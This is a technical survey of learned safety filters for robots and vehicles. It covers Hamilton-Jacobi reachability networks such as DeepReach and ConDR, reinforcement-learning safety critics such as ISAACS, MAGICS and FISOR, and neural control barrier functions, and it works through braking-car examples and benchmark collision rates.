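Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, proved that a value function learned this way approaches the true one if the largest residual over all states, not just the average, goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true solution is smooth, but even Air3D has an unsafe set with kinks in its boundary. In practice, training stops with some residual left, so it matters a great deal whether the learned value is above or below the true one.

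Suppose again that the network overstates V by 3 m, with the car 23 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The true value is −2 m, but the network gives +1 m, so the filter treats the state as recoverable. Even if the car now brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 5.7 m/s. If the network instead understates V by 3 m, the filter starts braking 28 m from the wall rather than 25 m, and the car stops 3 m short of it. DeepReach's loss penalizes positive and negative residuals of the same size equally.

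Training on the equality can even favour the dangerous side. Imagine a conveyor that carries a robot towards a long wall at 1 m/s, while the robot can only move sideways, at up to 1 m/s. Moving sideways doesn't help, so V = d − τ. Now consider the function

W = d − min(τ, |y|)

where y is the robot's sideways distance from an arbitrary line on the floor. On that line W = d, as if the wall never came any closer. Yet W equals the margin at τ = 0, never exceeds it, and has r = 0 everywhere except at its kinks, where y = 0 or |y| = τ. Random samples almost never land there. A network would round off the ridge at y = 0, leaving a thin strip where r is about −1, which few samples would hit. A function that understated V by the same amount would have r = 2 throughout the region |y| < τ, and the loss would catch it at once.

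*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* proves that, for systems without disturbances, any function lies on or above the true value if it has bounded slopes, matches the margin at τ = 0, and satisfies the equality almost everywhere.

The solution is to drop the equality and aim for a subsolution, a function W that never exceeds the margin and has r ≥ 0. If the system starts in a state where W is zero or more, and the controller always takes the action that attains the maximum in H, then W changes at a rate of at least r under any allowed disturbance, so it never falls. The margin is at least W, so it also stays non-negative until the horizon ends. W may be far below the true value, but every state where it is zero or more is safe.

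### ConDR: training towards the safe side

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, built DeepReach's training around this idea. Their first step makes one of the two conditions automatic by writing the value as

V(x, τ) = g(x) − τ · softplus(N(x, τ))

Softplus is a smooth function whose output is always positive, so V equals the margin at τ = 0 and lies below it afterwards, whatever the network's weights. The condition on r has no such shortcut, and training must enforce it through the loss. ConDR aims for r ≥ ε instead of r ≥ 0, where ε is a small positive safety margin, so that a residual that misses its target by less than ε still has the right sign. In this report's sign convention the loss averages three terms over the sampled points:

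| Term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, ε − r) | 1 | penalises r only when it is below ε |
| min(\|r − ε\|, g − V) | 1.2 | keeps V from sinking needlessly |
| max(0, r − ε) | 0.15 | mildly penalises r above ε, to help optimisation |

With the first term alone, a network could mark every state as unsafe and incur no penalty, because a huge output N pushes V far below zero everywhere and makes r large and positive. The second term prevents this by requiring that, at each point, either r is close to ε or V is close to the margin. This restores the part of the original equation that a subsolution need not satisfy.

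Let V_ε be the exact solution of the equation with r − ε in place of r. The first theorem states that

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original equation. For the lower bound, subtracting ετ from the true value raises its r by exactly ε, which gives a subsolution of the shifted equation, and V_ε is at least as large as every such subsolution. For the braking car with ε = 0.4 m/s and a horizon of 2.5 seconds, V_ε would be at most 1 m below the true value and would never mark an unsafe state as safe.

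This theorem applies to V_ε but not to the trained network, which meets r ≥ ε only approximately and is checked only at sampled points during training. A second result covers imperfect networks. If r is at least −δ at every state and time, V is too high by at most δτ, so raising the override threshold by δ times the full horizon restores safety. Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random samples. Using a conformal bound of the kind that *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) introduced for learned safe sets, they could state with 99.9% confidence that the violation stays below δ on 99% of the sampled distribution. The violation could be of any size on the other 1%, whereas the second result requires the bound to hold at every state and time, which only exhaustive verification could establish.

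### What ConDR achieved in tests

Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with MADR and with the version of DeepReach that has the boundary condition built in. They tested the methods on Air3D, a six-variable version of the same game (Air6D), a nine-variable system of three cooperating vehicles, and a 13-variable quadrotor. ConDR violated the subsolution conditions at 1 to 3% of sampled states, depending on the system, and the other two methods did so at 25 to 52%.

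The true value is known for the two aircraft games, Air3D and Air6D. ConDR's value was at or below the true value at 96% of states in Air3D and 99% in Air6D, while the other methods ranged from 44% to 66%. In Air6D, ConDR marked 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach and 2.0% for MADR.

They then ran each value function as a filter with a threshold of zero, from 400 starting states per trained network. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

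| System and starting states | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, known safe, simple pursuer | 17.8 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Air3D, known safe, learned pursuer | 21.5 | 4.0 | 17.2 | 0.4 |
| Air6D, known safe, simple pursuer | 14.0 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Air6D, known safe, learned pursuer | 16.0 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Air3D, not checked | 26.5 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 4.7 |
| Air6D, not checked | 18.2 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
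| Three vehicles, not checked | 15.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Quadrotor, not checked | 8.5 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

ConDR has the lowest rate in every row, and it intervened about as often as the others except on the quadrotor, where it overrode 1.4% of steps compared with 0.6% for DeepReach. But most of its rates are well above zero. Failure may have been unavoidable from some of the unchecked starting states, which would explain part of the rates in the last four rows. This doesn't explain the 7.8% in Air6D, where every run started from a state that is safe according to the true solution.

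One likely reason is that a filter uses the slopes of V as well as its sign. It uses the slopes to choose the evasive action near the boundary of the safe set, where small errors matter most. An experiment on Air3D supports this explanation. When Givens and colleagues trained with only the first loss term, the network marked every state as unsafe, as expected, so the fallback was always in control. The aircraft crashed in 35% of runs, about twice as often as with no filter.

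A simpler way to be cautious is to train DeepReach as usual and raise the override threshold afterwards. In Air3D this also eliminated collisions, but DeepReach and MADR then intervened 60 to 80% more often than ConDR. ConDR's advantage was less clear in Air6D. When Givens and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that ConDR and DeepReach had equal false-safe rates, the two methods' unsafe sets were practically the same size.

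### How much model error the margin covers

The margin ε also gives some protection against errors in the equations of motion. If r ≥ ε holds everywhere under the modelled equations, and the true equations change H by no more than ε, then r is still non-negative for the real machine and the subsolution argument still applies. To test this, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction M, while the filter kept using the original speeds. For networks trained with ε between 0.02 and 0.10, collision rates stayed roughly steady until M reached about ε, then rose. With ε = 0, performance worsened almost as quickly as DeepReach's. However, raising ε reduced accuracy, with the overlap between the learned and true unsafe sets shrinking roughly in proportion to ε.

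The close match between M and ε depends on the benchmark's units, because ε limits the error in H, not in speed or braking rate. For the car with a 2.5-second horizon, V changes by up to 2.5 m for each m/s of speed. Losing 1 m/s² of braking therefore changes H by up to 2.5 m/s, so ε would have to be 2.5 m/s to cover it. This would lower the safety value by 6.25 m at 20 m/s, although the weaker brakes lengthen the stop by only 3.6 m. When engineers know which part of the model may be wrong, including that error in the disturbance bound lowers the safety value less than covering it with ε.

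## Training a safety value function by reinforcement learning

DeepReach and its successors need the equations of motion as formulas. For many machines, the only model available is a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Reinforcement learning needs only examples of transitions, so it can train a safety value function from a simulator or even from recorded data. However, the training target must differ from the usual one in reinforcement learning.

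### Why a sum of rewards is the wrong target

The standard algorithm, Q-learning, trains a network Q(x, u) to predict the discounted sum of rewards after action u in state x. Discounting weakens a fixed failure penalty, so a state from which a crash is certain but distant can receive a similar value to a safe one. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues point this out in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) and divide the penalty by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. The exact sum is then positive in safe states and negative in all others. However, at γ = 0.99 the penalty grows from 100 at the first step to about 15,000 at step 500, and one network has to fit both.

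Another option is to sum only the costs of failure. The best achievable sum is zero throughout the safe set and positive outside it. A network never outputs exactly zero, so the boundary depends on an arbitrary cut-off. A worst-case value is easier to use because it is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the sum in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* by substituting it for the worst-case value in their method. The task reward fell on all eight tasks because the network marked large safe regions as unsafe, and on two tasks the policy also exceeded the cost limit.

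### The discounted safety Bellman equation

For a system without disturbances, the safety value satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) }

The smallest margin from now on is either the current margin or the smallest future one. Q-learning would start with a guess for V, compute the right-hand side of the equation, use the result as the new guess and repeat. This can fail because the equation has many solutions. For example, if no margin is below −100, V = −100 everywhere is a solution, and an iteration that starts there never changes that guess.

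The 2019 paper by Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues removed the false solutions by mixing in the present margin:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) }

If two guesses of the value function differ by at most e at every state, they differ by at most γe after one update, because the maximum and minimum cannot enlarge the difference and the factor γ shrinks it. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues.

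Discounting biases the estimate towards optimism. The present margin is never smaller than the true safety value, so mixing it in can only raise the result. Suppose the margin is 5 now and the next state, which the controller cannot avoid, has a value of −1. The true value is then −1. At γ = 0.8, the equation gives 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−1) = +0.2, which marks an unsafe state as safe. At γ = 0.99, it gives −0.94.

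A discount factor of γ = 0.99 is still too low when failure is many steps away. The braking car at 24 m and 20 m/s has a true value of −1 m and hits the wall after two seconds. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, the exact solution of the discounted equation is about +1.1 m, so even a perfectly trained network would classify the state as recoverable. At γ = 0.999, the solution is about −0.8 m. Engineers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, but this slows convergence, since halving an error can take 69 rounds of updates at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999.

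Other equations avoid the bias. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) develops an update that converges and still identifies the correct set of states. But Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that discounting can also make the values of distant failures tiny. If the value is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, a failure of −1 that is 500 steps ahead counts as −0.007, and a small fitting error can change its sign.

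One-step updates are also slow, because each update carries information about a failure back only one step. Chen and colleagues take the smallest margin over a random number of recorded steps, about 100 on average, and only sometimes include the network's estimate for the steps after that. Randomly leaving out the estimate makes the updates converge without discounting the margins, but the result is still optimistic when the number of steps is limited.

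In tests on a simulated humanoid robot with 37 joints, the one-step discounted method misclassified as safe 49 to 60% of the states from which the robot later failed, depending on the task. The multi-step method misclassified 0.2 to 6.5% of them. A one-step version without the discount did about as badly as the discounted one, so slow propagation explains most of the gap. On the real robot, the multi-step method's false-safe rate was 20% for balance and 31% for thrown balls, compared with 45% and 72% for the one-step discounted method. The reference labels came from recorded runs, not an exact solution, and the value function measures safety under one given policy rather than the best possible one.

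### ISAACS: training against an adversary

The equation above has no disturbance. ISAACS adds one, with three networks. The critic Q(x, u, d) estimates the safety value after action u and disturbance d. The safety policy chooses u, and the disturbance policy chooses d within the disturbance bound. Hsu and colleagues first train the safety policy without disturbances, then train a disturbance policy to defeat it. After that, all three networks train together:

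1. Draw a random starting state and pick a disturbance policy from a leaderboard of past ones, favouring those that have caused the most failures.
2. Simulate the current safety policy against it for up to 200 steps. Store every transition and its margin.
3. Draw stored transitions and move the critic's output towards (1 − γ)g′ + γ min{g′, Q(x′, u′, d′)}. Here x′ is the next state, g′ is its margin, and u′ and d′ are the current policies' choices there.
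4. Change the disturbance policy to lower Q. After several such updates, change the safety policy once, to raise Q.
5. Periodically play the newest policies against the leaderboards of both sides, and drop the worst performer from any leaderboard that is full.

The safety policy changes more slowly because the safety value assumes that the disturbance can respond to the controller. If both changed at the same rate, the disturbance policy would often attack weaknesses that the controller no longer had. The leaderboard helps because a controller trained only against the newest opponent may lose its ability to resist pushes from the right as it learns to resist pushes from the left.

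A simpler approach, domain randomization, draws the disturbances at random. It rarely finds the worst case because random disturbances partly cancel out. Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and may lose up to 2 m/s² of braking. If it loses the full 2 m/s² throughout, it needs 33.3 m to stop and always crashes. If the loss is redrawn at random ten times a second, it averages 1 m/s² and the car typically stops in about 28.6 m. The car would crash in well under 1% of runs, so a learner would get little feedback that it should brake earlier. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, a controller trained with random disturbances was much less robust to the worst case than the one from ISAACS.

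### How accurate the learned critic and controller were

Hsu and colleagues could compare the networks with the exact solution at every grid point for the five-variable robot car. The critic's false-safe rate was 1.4% and its false-unsafe rate was 20.4%. Discounting alone would bias the critic toward false-safe errors. It probably made more false-unsafe errors because it learns what the current safety policy can achieve, not what the best one could.

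The safety policy failed from 10.4% of the truly safe states under the grid solution's disturbance. A perfect critic would not prevent these failures, because it would correctly classify the state as recoverable and the fallback would still fail to recover. The learned disturbance was imperfect too, since 12% of the states from which the safety policy fails in the true worst case appeared safe in simulated runs against it. The ISAACS runtime filter therefore checks every disturbance within the bound instead of relying on the learned one.

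These results date from 2023. In the six-variable pursuit game from the newer MADR paper, ISAACS's evader lost to the exact pursuer in most games that started from barely safe states.

### MAGICS and convergence to an equilibrium

The discounted equation has a single solution, but that doesn't mean that networks trained against each other will find it. Suppose the controller chooses a number θ to raise the score

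J = θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/4

and the disturbance chooses ψ to lower it. The best reply to any θ is ψ = −2θ, which leaves J = −θ²/2, so the controller should choose θ = 0. But if both sides follow their own slopes in small steps of equal size, they spiral away from that point. They spiral towards it only if the disturbance learns more than twice as fast as the controller.

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this effect and adds a second correction. An ordinary critic update treats the two policies as fixed, although both will change in response to the new critic. *MAGICS* includes that response when it computes the critic's gradient, which requires second derivatives of the policies' objective with respect to the network weights.

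The main theorem is that training converges, with probability one, to a local equilibrium. There, no small change to the disturbance policy lowers the score, and no small change to the safety policy raises it once the disturbance has responded. The theorem holds if training starts close enough to the equilibrium and the disturbance learns sufficiently faster than the controller. The slopes must also be smooth, the sampling noise must average to zero, and the step sizes must shrink on a suitable schedule, with the critic's shrinking fastest.

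Nobody can check in advance whether the starting weights are close enough. The theorem also does not bound the distance between the learned value and the true one. A safety policy that no small change can improve may still fail from many recoverable states. With soft actor-critic, the algorithm that ISAACS extends, the exact calculation made each training step take about 10.5 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues used an approximation that reduced this to 1.8 times, but the proof does not account for the approximation's error.

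In tests on a simulated pendulum, the benefit of MAGICS depended on the underlying algorithm. Wang and colleagues set controllers against the disturbance that MAGICS had trained. With advantage actor-critic, a simpler algorithm, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of games and the conventional one won 59.6%. With soft actor-critic, the figures were 66.5% and 61.3%.

They also trained MAGICS and ISAACS controllers for a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, using simulated pulls of up to 50 N. When a person then tugged the real robot, it stayed up for 25 seconds with MAGICS under pulls that peaked above 120 N, but fell with ISAACS under a smaller peak force. This is weak evidence for a general advantage, because a person cannot repeat the same pulls. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a larger problem, training a filter for a robot that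 plays a touchdown game against an opponent, with 62 observed variables and 12 action variables.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Some machines have no adequate simulator, and causing failures on the real machine is too dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions, but such data often contains few failures. If every driver in a log braked in time, the log contains no state with a negative safety value, so a critic trained on it has no examples showing that a car at 24 m and 20 m/s cannot stop.

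The maximum over actions creates another difficulty, because it tends to select estimates that are too high. The network can only extrapolate the value of an action that nobody tried. Suppose 20 actions all have a true value of −1, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 20 estimates will average about +0.9, so the state appears safe. A learner with a simulator would try the action with the largest estimate, fail and correct the estimate, but with a fixed dataset the error remains and spreads to earlier states.

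Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, therefore uses only recorded actions. It uses expectile regression to fit V(x) to the values of the actions recorded in similar states. Errors where an action's value is above V count nine times as much as errors where it is below, which pulls V towards the value of the best recorded action.

Once V is fixed, FISOR trains the task policy by selectively imitating recorded actions. In states that it classifies as recoverable, it copies only actions that keep the safety value non-negative, and favours those with high reward. In other states, it favours actions that reduce the violation most. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which later used the same safety value, also warns that training the policy and the value functions together can be unstable.

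Zheng and colleagues report that FISOR was the only one of seven methods to meet the safety criterion on all 26 benchmark tasks. The criterion allowed some failures, since it only required an average cost per episode below 10 on the harder tasks and below 5 on the rest. FISOR's average cost rounded to zero on only seven tasks.

Wang and Zhang recently compared methods with an exact solution on a simulated car with three state variables, which drives at constant speed and steers around one round obstacle. Their method, MoViL, replaces the safety value with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first network learns which states can avoid failure for one step. Each later network learns which states have a recorded action that leads, without failure, to a state the previous network accepted. The targets are always zero or one, so the effect of distant failures does not fade. Wang and Zhang also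 tested FVI, a method that uses the known equations of motion.

| Method | Equations of motion | Unsafe states called safe (%) | Safe states called unsafe (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | unknown | 0.00 | 5.52 | 84 |
| MoViL | unknown | 0.42 | 0.62 | 46 |
| FVI | known | 0.21 | 0.91 | 2,985 |

FISOR uses the discounted equation but errs toward caution, possibly because of expectile regression. Suppose a quarter of the recorded actions in some state lead to a value of +0.1 and the rest to −0.5. The true value is +0.1 and the plain average is −0.35. The nine-to-one weighting gives −0.05, which is closer to the true value but still has the wrong sign.

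MoViL was accurate here partly because its data were unusually good. The 200,000 transitions included many starts near the obstacle and many turns at full lock, the manoeuvres that define the boundary. Wang and Zhang prove that the method recovers a safe region if the outcome of each action is certain, the network's errors are small at every state, and, in every state of that region, a large enough share of the recorded actions keep the system inside it. An ordinary driving log would rarely meet the last condition, because drivers seldom steer at full lock just before an obstacle.

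MoViL's average cost stayed within the limit of 10 on all 17 robot and driving tasks. FISOR exceeded the limit on one driving task, with an average cost of 12.6, but Zheng and colleagues' own run of FISOR on that task had an average cost of only about 1.3. Such a large difference between two runs of one method makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

Sometimes the requirement is a limit on total cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends the safe set to this case by making it depend on a cost budget, and tests the method on a maritime navigation task. For a failure such as a collision, however, the budget is zero.

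Neither FISOR nor MoViL trains against an adversary. A dataset contains only the disturbances that occurred during recording, so an engineer cannot tell from a drone log recorded in a calm week which states are recoverable in a gale. The engineer can specify a stronger wind in the disturbance bound, but cannot compute its effect without a model or a simulator.

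## Training a barrier function and correcting actions with it

The basic override rule does nothing until the next step would leave the safe set, and then applies the fallback in full. A control barrier function replaces this switch with a correction that grows as the system nears the boundary. Training is also less constrained, because the network can learn any of the many functions that serve as a barrier instead of having to match the unique safety value.

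### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

A barrier h(x) is negative throughout the failure set, and its safe set is the region where h ≥ 0. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive and has units of 1/s. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary, where h is zero. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. For h to be a valid barrier, the actuators must be able to meet the condition at every state where h ≥ 0, which is the hardest requirement to satisfy.

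As with the safety value, dh/dt equals ∇h · f(x, u). The action enters most machines' equations of motion linearly, so the condition becomes a linear inequality p · u ≥ q, where p and q depend only on the state. The filter looks for the allowed action closest to the task policy's proposal:

minimise |u − u_task|² subject to p · u ≥ q and the actuator limits

This is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve at every control step. If the proposed action u_task satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds p(q − p · u_task)/|p|² to it, provided the result stays within the actuator limits. In a car, this divides the correction between braking and steering according to how strongly each affects h.

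The braking car has a ready-made barrier in its safety value, h = d − v²/(2a). Its rate of change is −v + vu/a, so the condition becomes

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

At 30 m and 20 m/s with a = 8 m/s², h is 5 m. With α = 1, the filter requires at least 8 × (1 − 5/20) = 6 m/s² of braking. If the task policy coasts, the filter makes the car brake at 6 m/s², but if the policy already brakes at 7 m/s², the filter doesn't change the action.

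### What α changes

A larger α lets the car get closer before the filter acts:

| α (1/s) | Braking required at 30 m and 20 m/s (m/s²) | Distance at which the filter first acts at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 65 |
| 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 26 |

In theory every α in the table is safe, because α does not change the set where h ≥ 0. But a real filter acts at intervals, and at ten steps a second the filter with α = 20 fails. At 26 m, h is 1 m and the filter still permits coasting. One step later the car is at 24 m, h is −1 m, and a collision is unavoidable.

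*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) uses a discrete-time version of the condition, which requires h at the next state to be at least (1 − γ) times its current value, with γ between 0 and 1. Here γ corresponds to α times the step length and is not a discount factor. At γ = 1, the condition only requires h to be non-negative at the next state, which is the basic override check. In the example, α = 20 would correspond to γ = 2, which is outside the permitted range.

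*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) varied α from 0.01 to 100 for a team of simulated robots. Fewer robots reached their goals at the lowest value, and more collided at the highest. The results hardly changed between 0.1 and 10.

### When the program has no solution

Engineers without a safety value often try the plain margin as the barrier. For the car this is h = d, whose rate of change is −v. The braking action does not appear in it, so the program has nothing to adjust. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, describe the usual remedy, a high-order barrier, which applies the condition repeatedly until the action appears. The first application gives a new function, ψ = α₁d − v. Applying the condition again, to ψ, gives

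u ≥ (α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂d

With α₁ = α₂ = 1, the barrier condition requires 10 m/s² of braking when the car is 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. The brakes deliver at most 8 m/s², so the program has no solution, although full braking would still stop the car 5 m short of the wall. At 24 m and the same speed, a collision is unavoidable, but ψ is still positive, so the high-order barrier classifies the state as safe.

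*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same equations of motion with no speed limit and finds that the only valid choice is α₁ = 0, which forbids any movement towards the wall. A top speed makes other choices possible, because the braking required on the boundary ψ = 0 is α₁v, which the brakes can supply up to v = a/α₁. A car with a top speed of 20 m/s could use α₁ = 0.4, but at that speed it would have to stay at least 50 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance.

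A mismatch between the barrier and the disturbance bound has the same effect. Suppose the car may lose 1 m/s² of braking, and the engineer adds this loss to the program but keeps the old h. At 25 m and 20 m/s, h is zero and the program requires 9 m/s² of braking. The engineer must also compute the barrier for the weaker brakes, which gives h = d − v²/14. The program then requires exactly 8 m/s² on the new barrier's boundary.

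A valid barrier has, by definition, an allowed action at every state in its safe set, so the barrier check can run out of actions only if h is not valid or if several barriers apply at once and conflict. Chauhan and Garg attribute such dead ends to the check looking only one step ahead, but by this reasoning, looking further ahead compensates for flaws in the barrier, which learned barriers usually have.

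### Training a neural barrier

The standard recipe turns each requirement on h into a loss, with a small constant ε to keep the network away from the borderline:

| Loss | Where it applies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, ε − h) | states with a safe label | makes h positive there |
| max(0, ε + h) | failure states | makes h negative there |
| max(0, ε − dh/dt − αh) | all sampled states | enforces the barrier condition |

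So and colleagues point out that training without the first loss can produce a barrier whose safe set is tiny or empty. When the loss is included, the barrier depends on where the safe labels come from.

The easiest method labels every state outside the obstacles as safe, including that of the car at 24 m and 20 m/s. If h were positive there and the condition held from then on, the car would never hit the wall, but a collision from that state is unavoidable. So no function can bring all three losses to zero, and training ends in a compromise that violates the barrier condition somewhere. Overly cautious labels avoid this contradiction but often make the safe set needlessly small.

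Simulating the policy gives better labels. In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues run the current policy for 32 steps from a state and label that state safe only if no collision occurs. With four steps, a smaller share of robots avoided collisions, because a collision can become unavoidable more than four steps before it happens. With 64 steps, no robot collided, but training took longer to converge.

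*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a set of emergency manoeuvres within the actuator limits. It labels a state safe if at least one manoeuvre avoids the obstacles. The simulator is a learned model of the vehicle, so its errors carry over to the labels.

The method of So and colleagues does not need safe labels. It takes any policy π and trains a network to predict the smallest margin the system will reach if it follows π from now on. This value cannot fall while the system follows π, so wherever it is non-negative, π's action meets the barrier condition for any α. The exact function is therefore a valid barrier, and its safe set contains every state from which π stays safe.

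A poor policy gives a small safe set. If π brakes the car at only 4 m/s², the barrier is d − v²/8, and the car must stay at least 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s. To enlarge the safe set, So and colleagues repeat the process with the filtered controller as the next π. On a system with the same equations as the car, the safe set covered almost all of the true one after two rounds. They also applied the method to a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables.

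### Training and filtering within actuator limits

*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) alternates between a critic that searches for states where the program fails because the required action exceeds the limits, and a learner that changes the barrier to remove those states. In tests on a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with ten state variables and four inputs, the system stayed safe in nearly 100% of trials. The critic can miss some failure states, so finding none doesn't show that none exist.

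Another approach, used by Vamsi and colleagues, always enforces the actuator limits but lets the program violate the barrier condition, with a penalty, when the two conflict. The program then always returns an action that the machine can carry out, though that action is not guaranteed to be safe. For the car at 24 m, it would return the hardest braking available.

Their filter also handles vehicles whose actions enter the equations nonlinearly, such as a car with tyres near their grip limit. The filter sets how fast the action changes instead of the action itself, and this rate enters the extended equations linearly.

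In tests on a simulated model racing car at 4 m/s, the planner alone was unsafe on 12 of 200 obstacle layouts that were not used to train the filter. With the filter, it was unsafe on none and succeeded just as often. If the layouts were independent samples from the conditions of use, zero failures in 200 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. A hand-written high-order barrier was unsafe in 29 to 35% of episodes because it assumed simpler equations of motion than the car's.

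In a separate benchmark, the filter stayed within the actuator limits in every episode. SABLAS, an earlier method that penalizes violations of the limits during training, stayed within them in 53% of episodes.

### Learning a cautious barrier from recorded data

Like a critic trained on recorded data, a barrier network may overrate states that the data do not cover. The filter then makes matters worse, because its corrections steer the machine away from the recorded routes. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, add a loss that lowers h at unfamiliar states:

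L_c = w × average over safe states x of τ ln Σ exp(h(x′)/τ)

The sum runs over the next states x′ that a learned model predicts for randomly chosen actions. The logarithm of the sum acts as a smooth maximum, so the loss mainly lowers the highest values of h among these states. The other losses keep h high at states labeled safe in the data. As a result, h is high only at states supported by the data, and the filter keeps the machine near such states.

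They tested this on a robot that navigates from overhead images. The table shows the average for two controllers that imitate recorded behaviour, each run 50 times with each filter.

| Filter | Collisions (%) | Reached the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 95 |
| Ordinary neural barrier | 11 | 73 |
| Conservative barrier | 0 | 90 |

A third controller, which steers straight for the goal, was harder to protect. It collided in 20% of runs with the ordinary barrier and 4% with the conservative one. Including it raises the average collision rates to 14% and 1.3%.

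When the robot received its exact position instead of an image, both barriers prevented every collision, so the extra loss made no difference to safety. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, however, the ordinary barrier raised the average safety cost from 1.49 to 2.34, while the conservative one lowered it to 0.59. FISOR's reachability-based policy had a cost of 0.01 but made almost no progress on the task. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee for their method.

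### Barriers for many agents

With 1,000 drones in one space, the joint state has thousands of variables. GCBF+ gives every drone a copy of the same barrier network. Each copy takes as input the drone's own state and the states of neighbours and obstacles within its sensing radius. The network processes these as a graph, with a weight for each neighbour, so it accepts any number of neighbours.

Neighbours enter and leave an agent's sensing radius, and if h jumped when they did, the argument that h cannot cross zero would fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a neighbour's influence on h, and the slope of that influence, to reach zero at the edge of the radius. They prove that if one such function satisfies the barrier condition exactly for every agent, it keeps a team of any size safe, but training only approximates such a function.

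Each agent's dh/dt also depends on its neighbours' actions, so the quadratic program has to choose all the actions together. In the tests, solving it centrally took too much computation beyond 32 agents. GCBF+ solves it only during training, and a second network learns to imitate the solutions from local observations. No quadratic program checks the actions at runtime, so the result is a learned safe policy rather than a filter.

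Training with eight agents and eight obstacles took Zhang and colleagues about three hours. In tests with linear equations of motion and up to 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, over 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision. With harder, nonlinear equations, such as those in a realistic model of a small drone, the success rate was somewhat above 55%, compared with less than 10% for an earlier version of the method. Crowding also caused deadlocks, in which agents stayed safe but blocked each other, because the goal-seeking controller had no way to resolve them.

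*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to teams that mix different kinds of robots. Each robot's input to the graph includes how much it can change its velocity in every direction within a short time. The network therefore receives different inputs for a car-like robot and one that can slide sideways, even when they move identically.

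When training used eight robots and testing used 128, 98.9% of the robots avoided all collisions and 95.2% also reached their goals. One or two robots per run still collided. With 32 robots among 32 obstacles, the figures were 95.3% and 82.3%. When the training team contained no car-like robots, average safety fell to 86% in tests that included them. The safety theorem again assumes a valid barrier and also continuous control, so it does not cover robots that update their actions at intervals.

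### Deep QP Safety Filter

*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) learns the term ∇h · f(x, u), which the quadratic program needs, using only recorded transitions and their margins, without the equations of motion. One network estimates a discounted safety value V^λ, and a second estimates how fast that value changes under each action. The training target for this rate comes from the change in value over one time step. Because the rate is linear in the action, the two networks supply everything the program needs. The user sets α afterwards, without retraining.

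Like the safety Bellman equation, the method relies on discounting to make its updates converge. Kim and Kim prove that each round of updates shrinks the largest error in both the value and the rate by a factor of e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the time step. At λ = 0.1 per second and Δt = 0.02 s, the errors shrink by 0.2% per round. Kim and Kim conclude that in the exact setting, the learned functions converge to the discounted value and its derivative, even where the value has kinks.

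In the exact setting, the networks can represent the functions without error. The proof for the value holds the action-dependent part of the rate fixed, and the proof for the rate holds the value fixed, but training updates both. The derivation also assumes that the value is differentiable, which Kim and Kim justify by the smoothness of their networks.

Even if training converged perfectly, it would converge to the discounted value, which, as So and colleagues note, generally no longer satisfies the barrier condition. At a state where V^λ is zero, the best available action may still let it fall at a rate of λ times the current margin. Lowering λ narrows this gap but slows convergence, as raising γ does.

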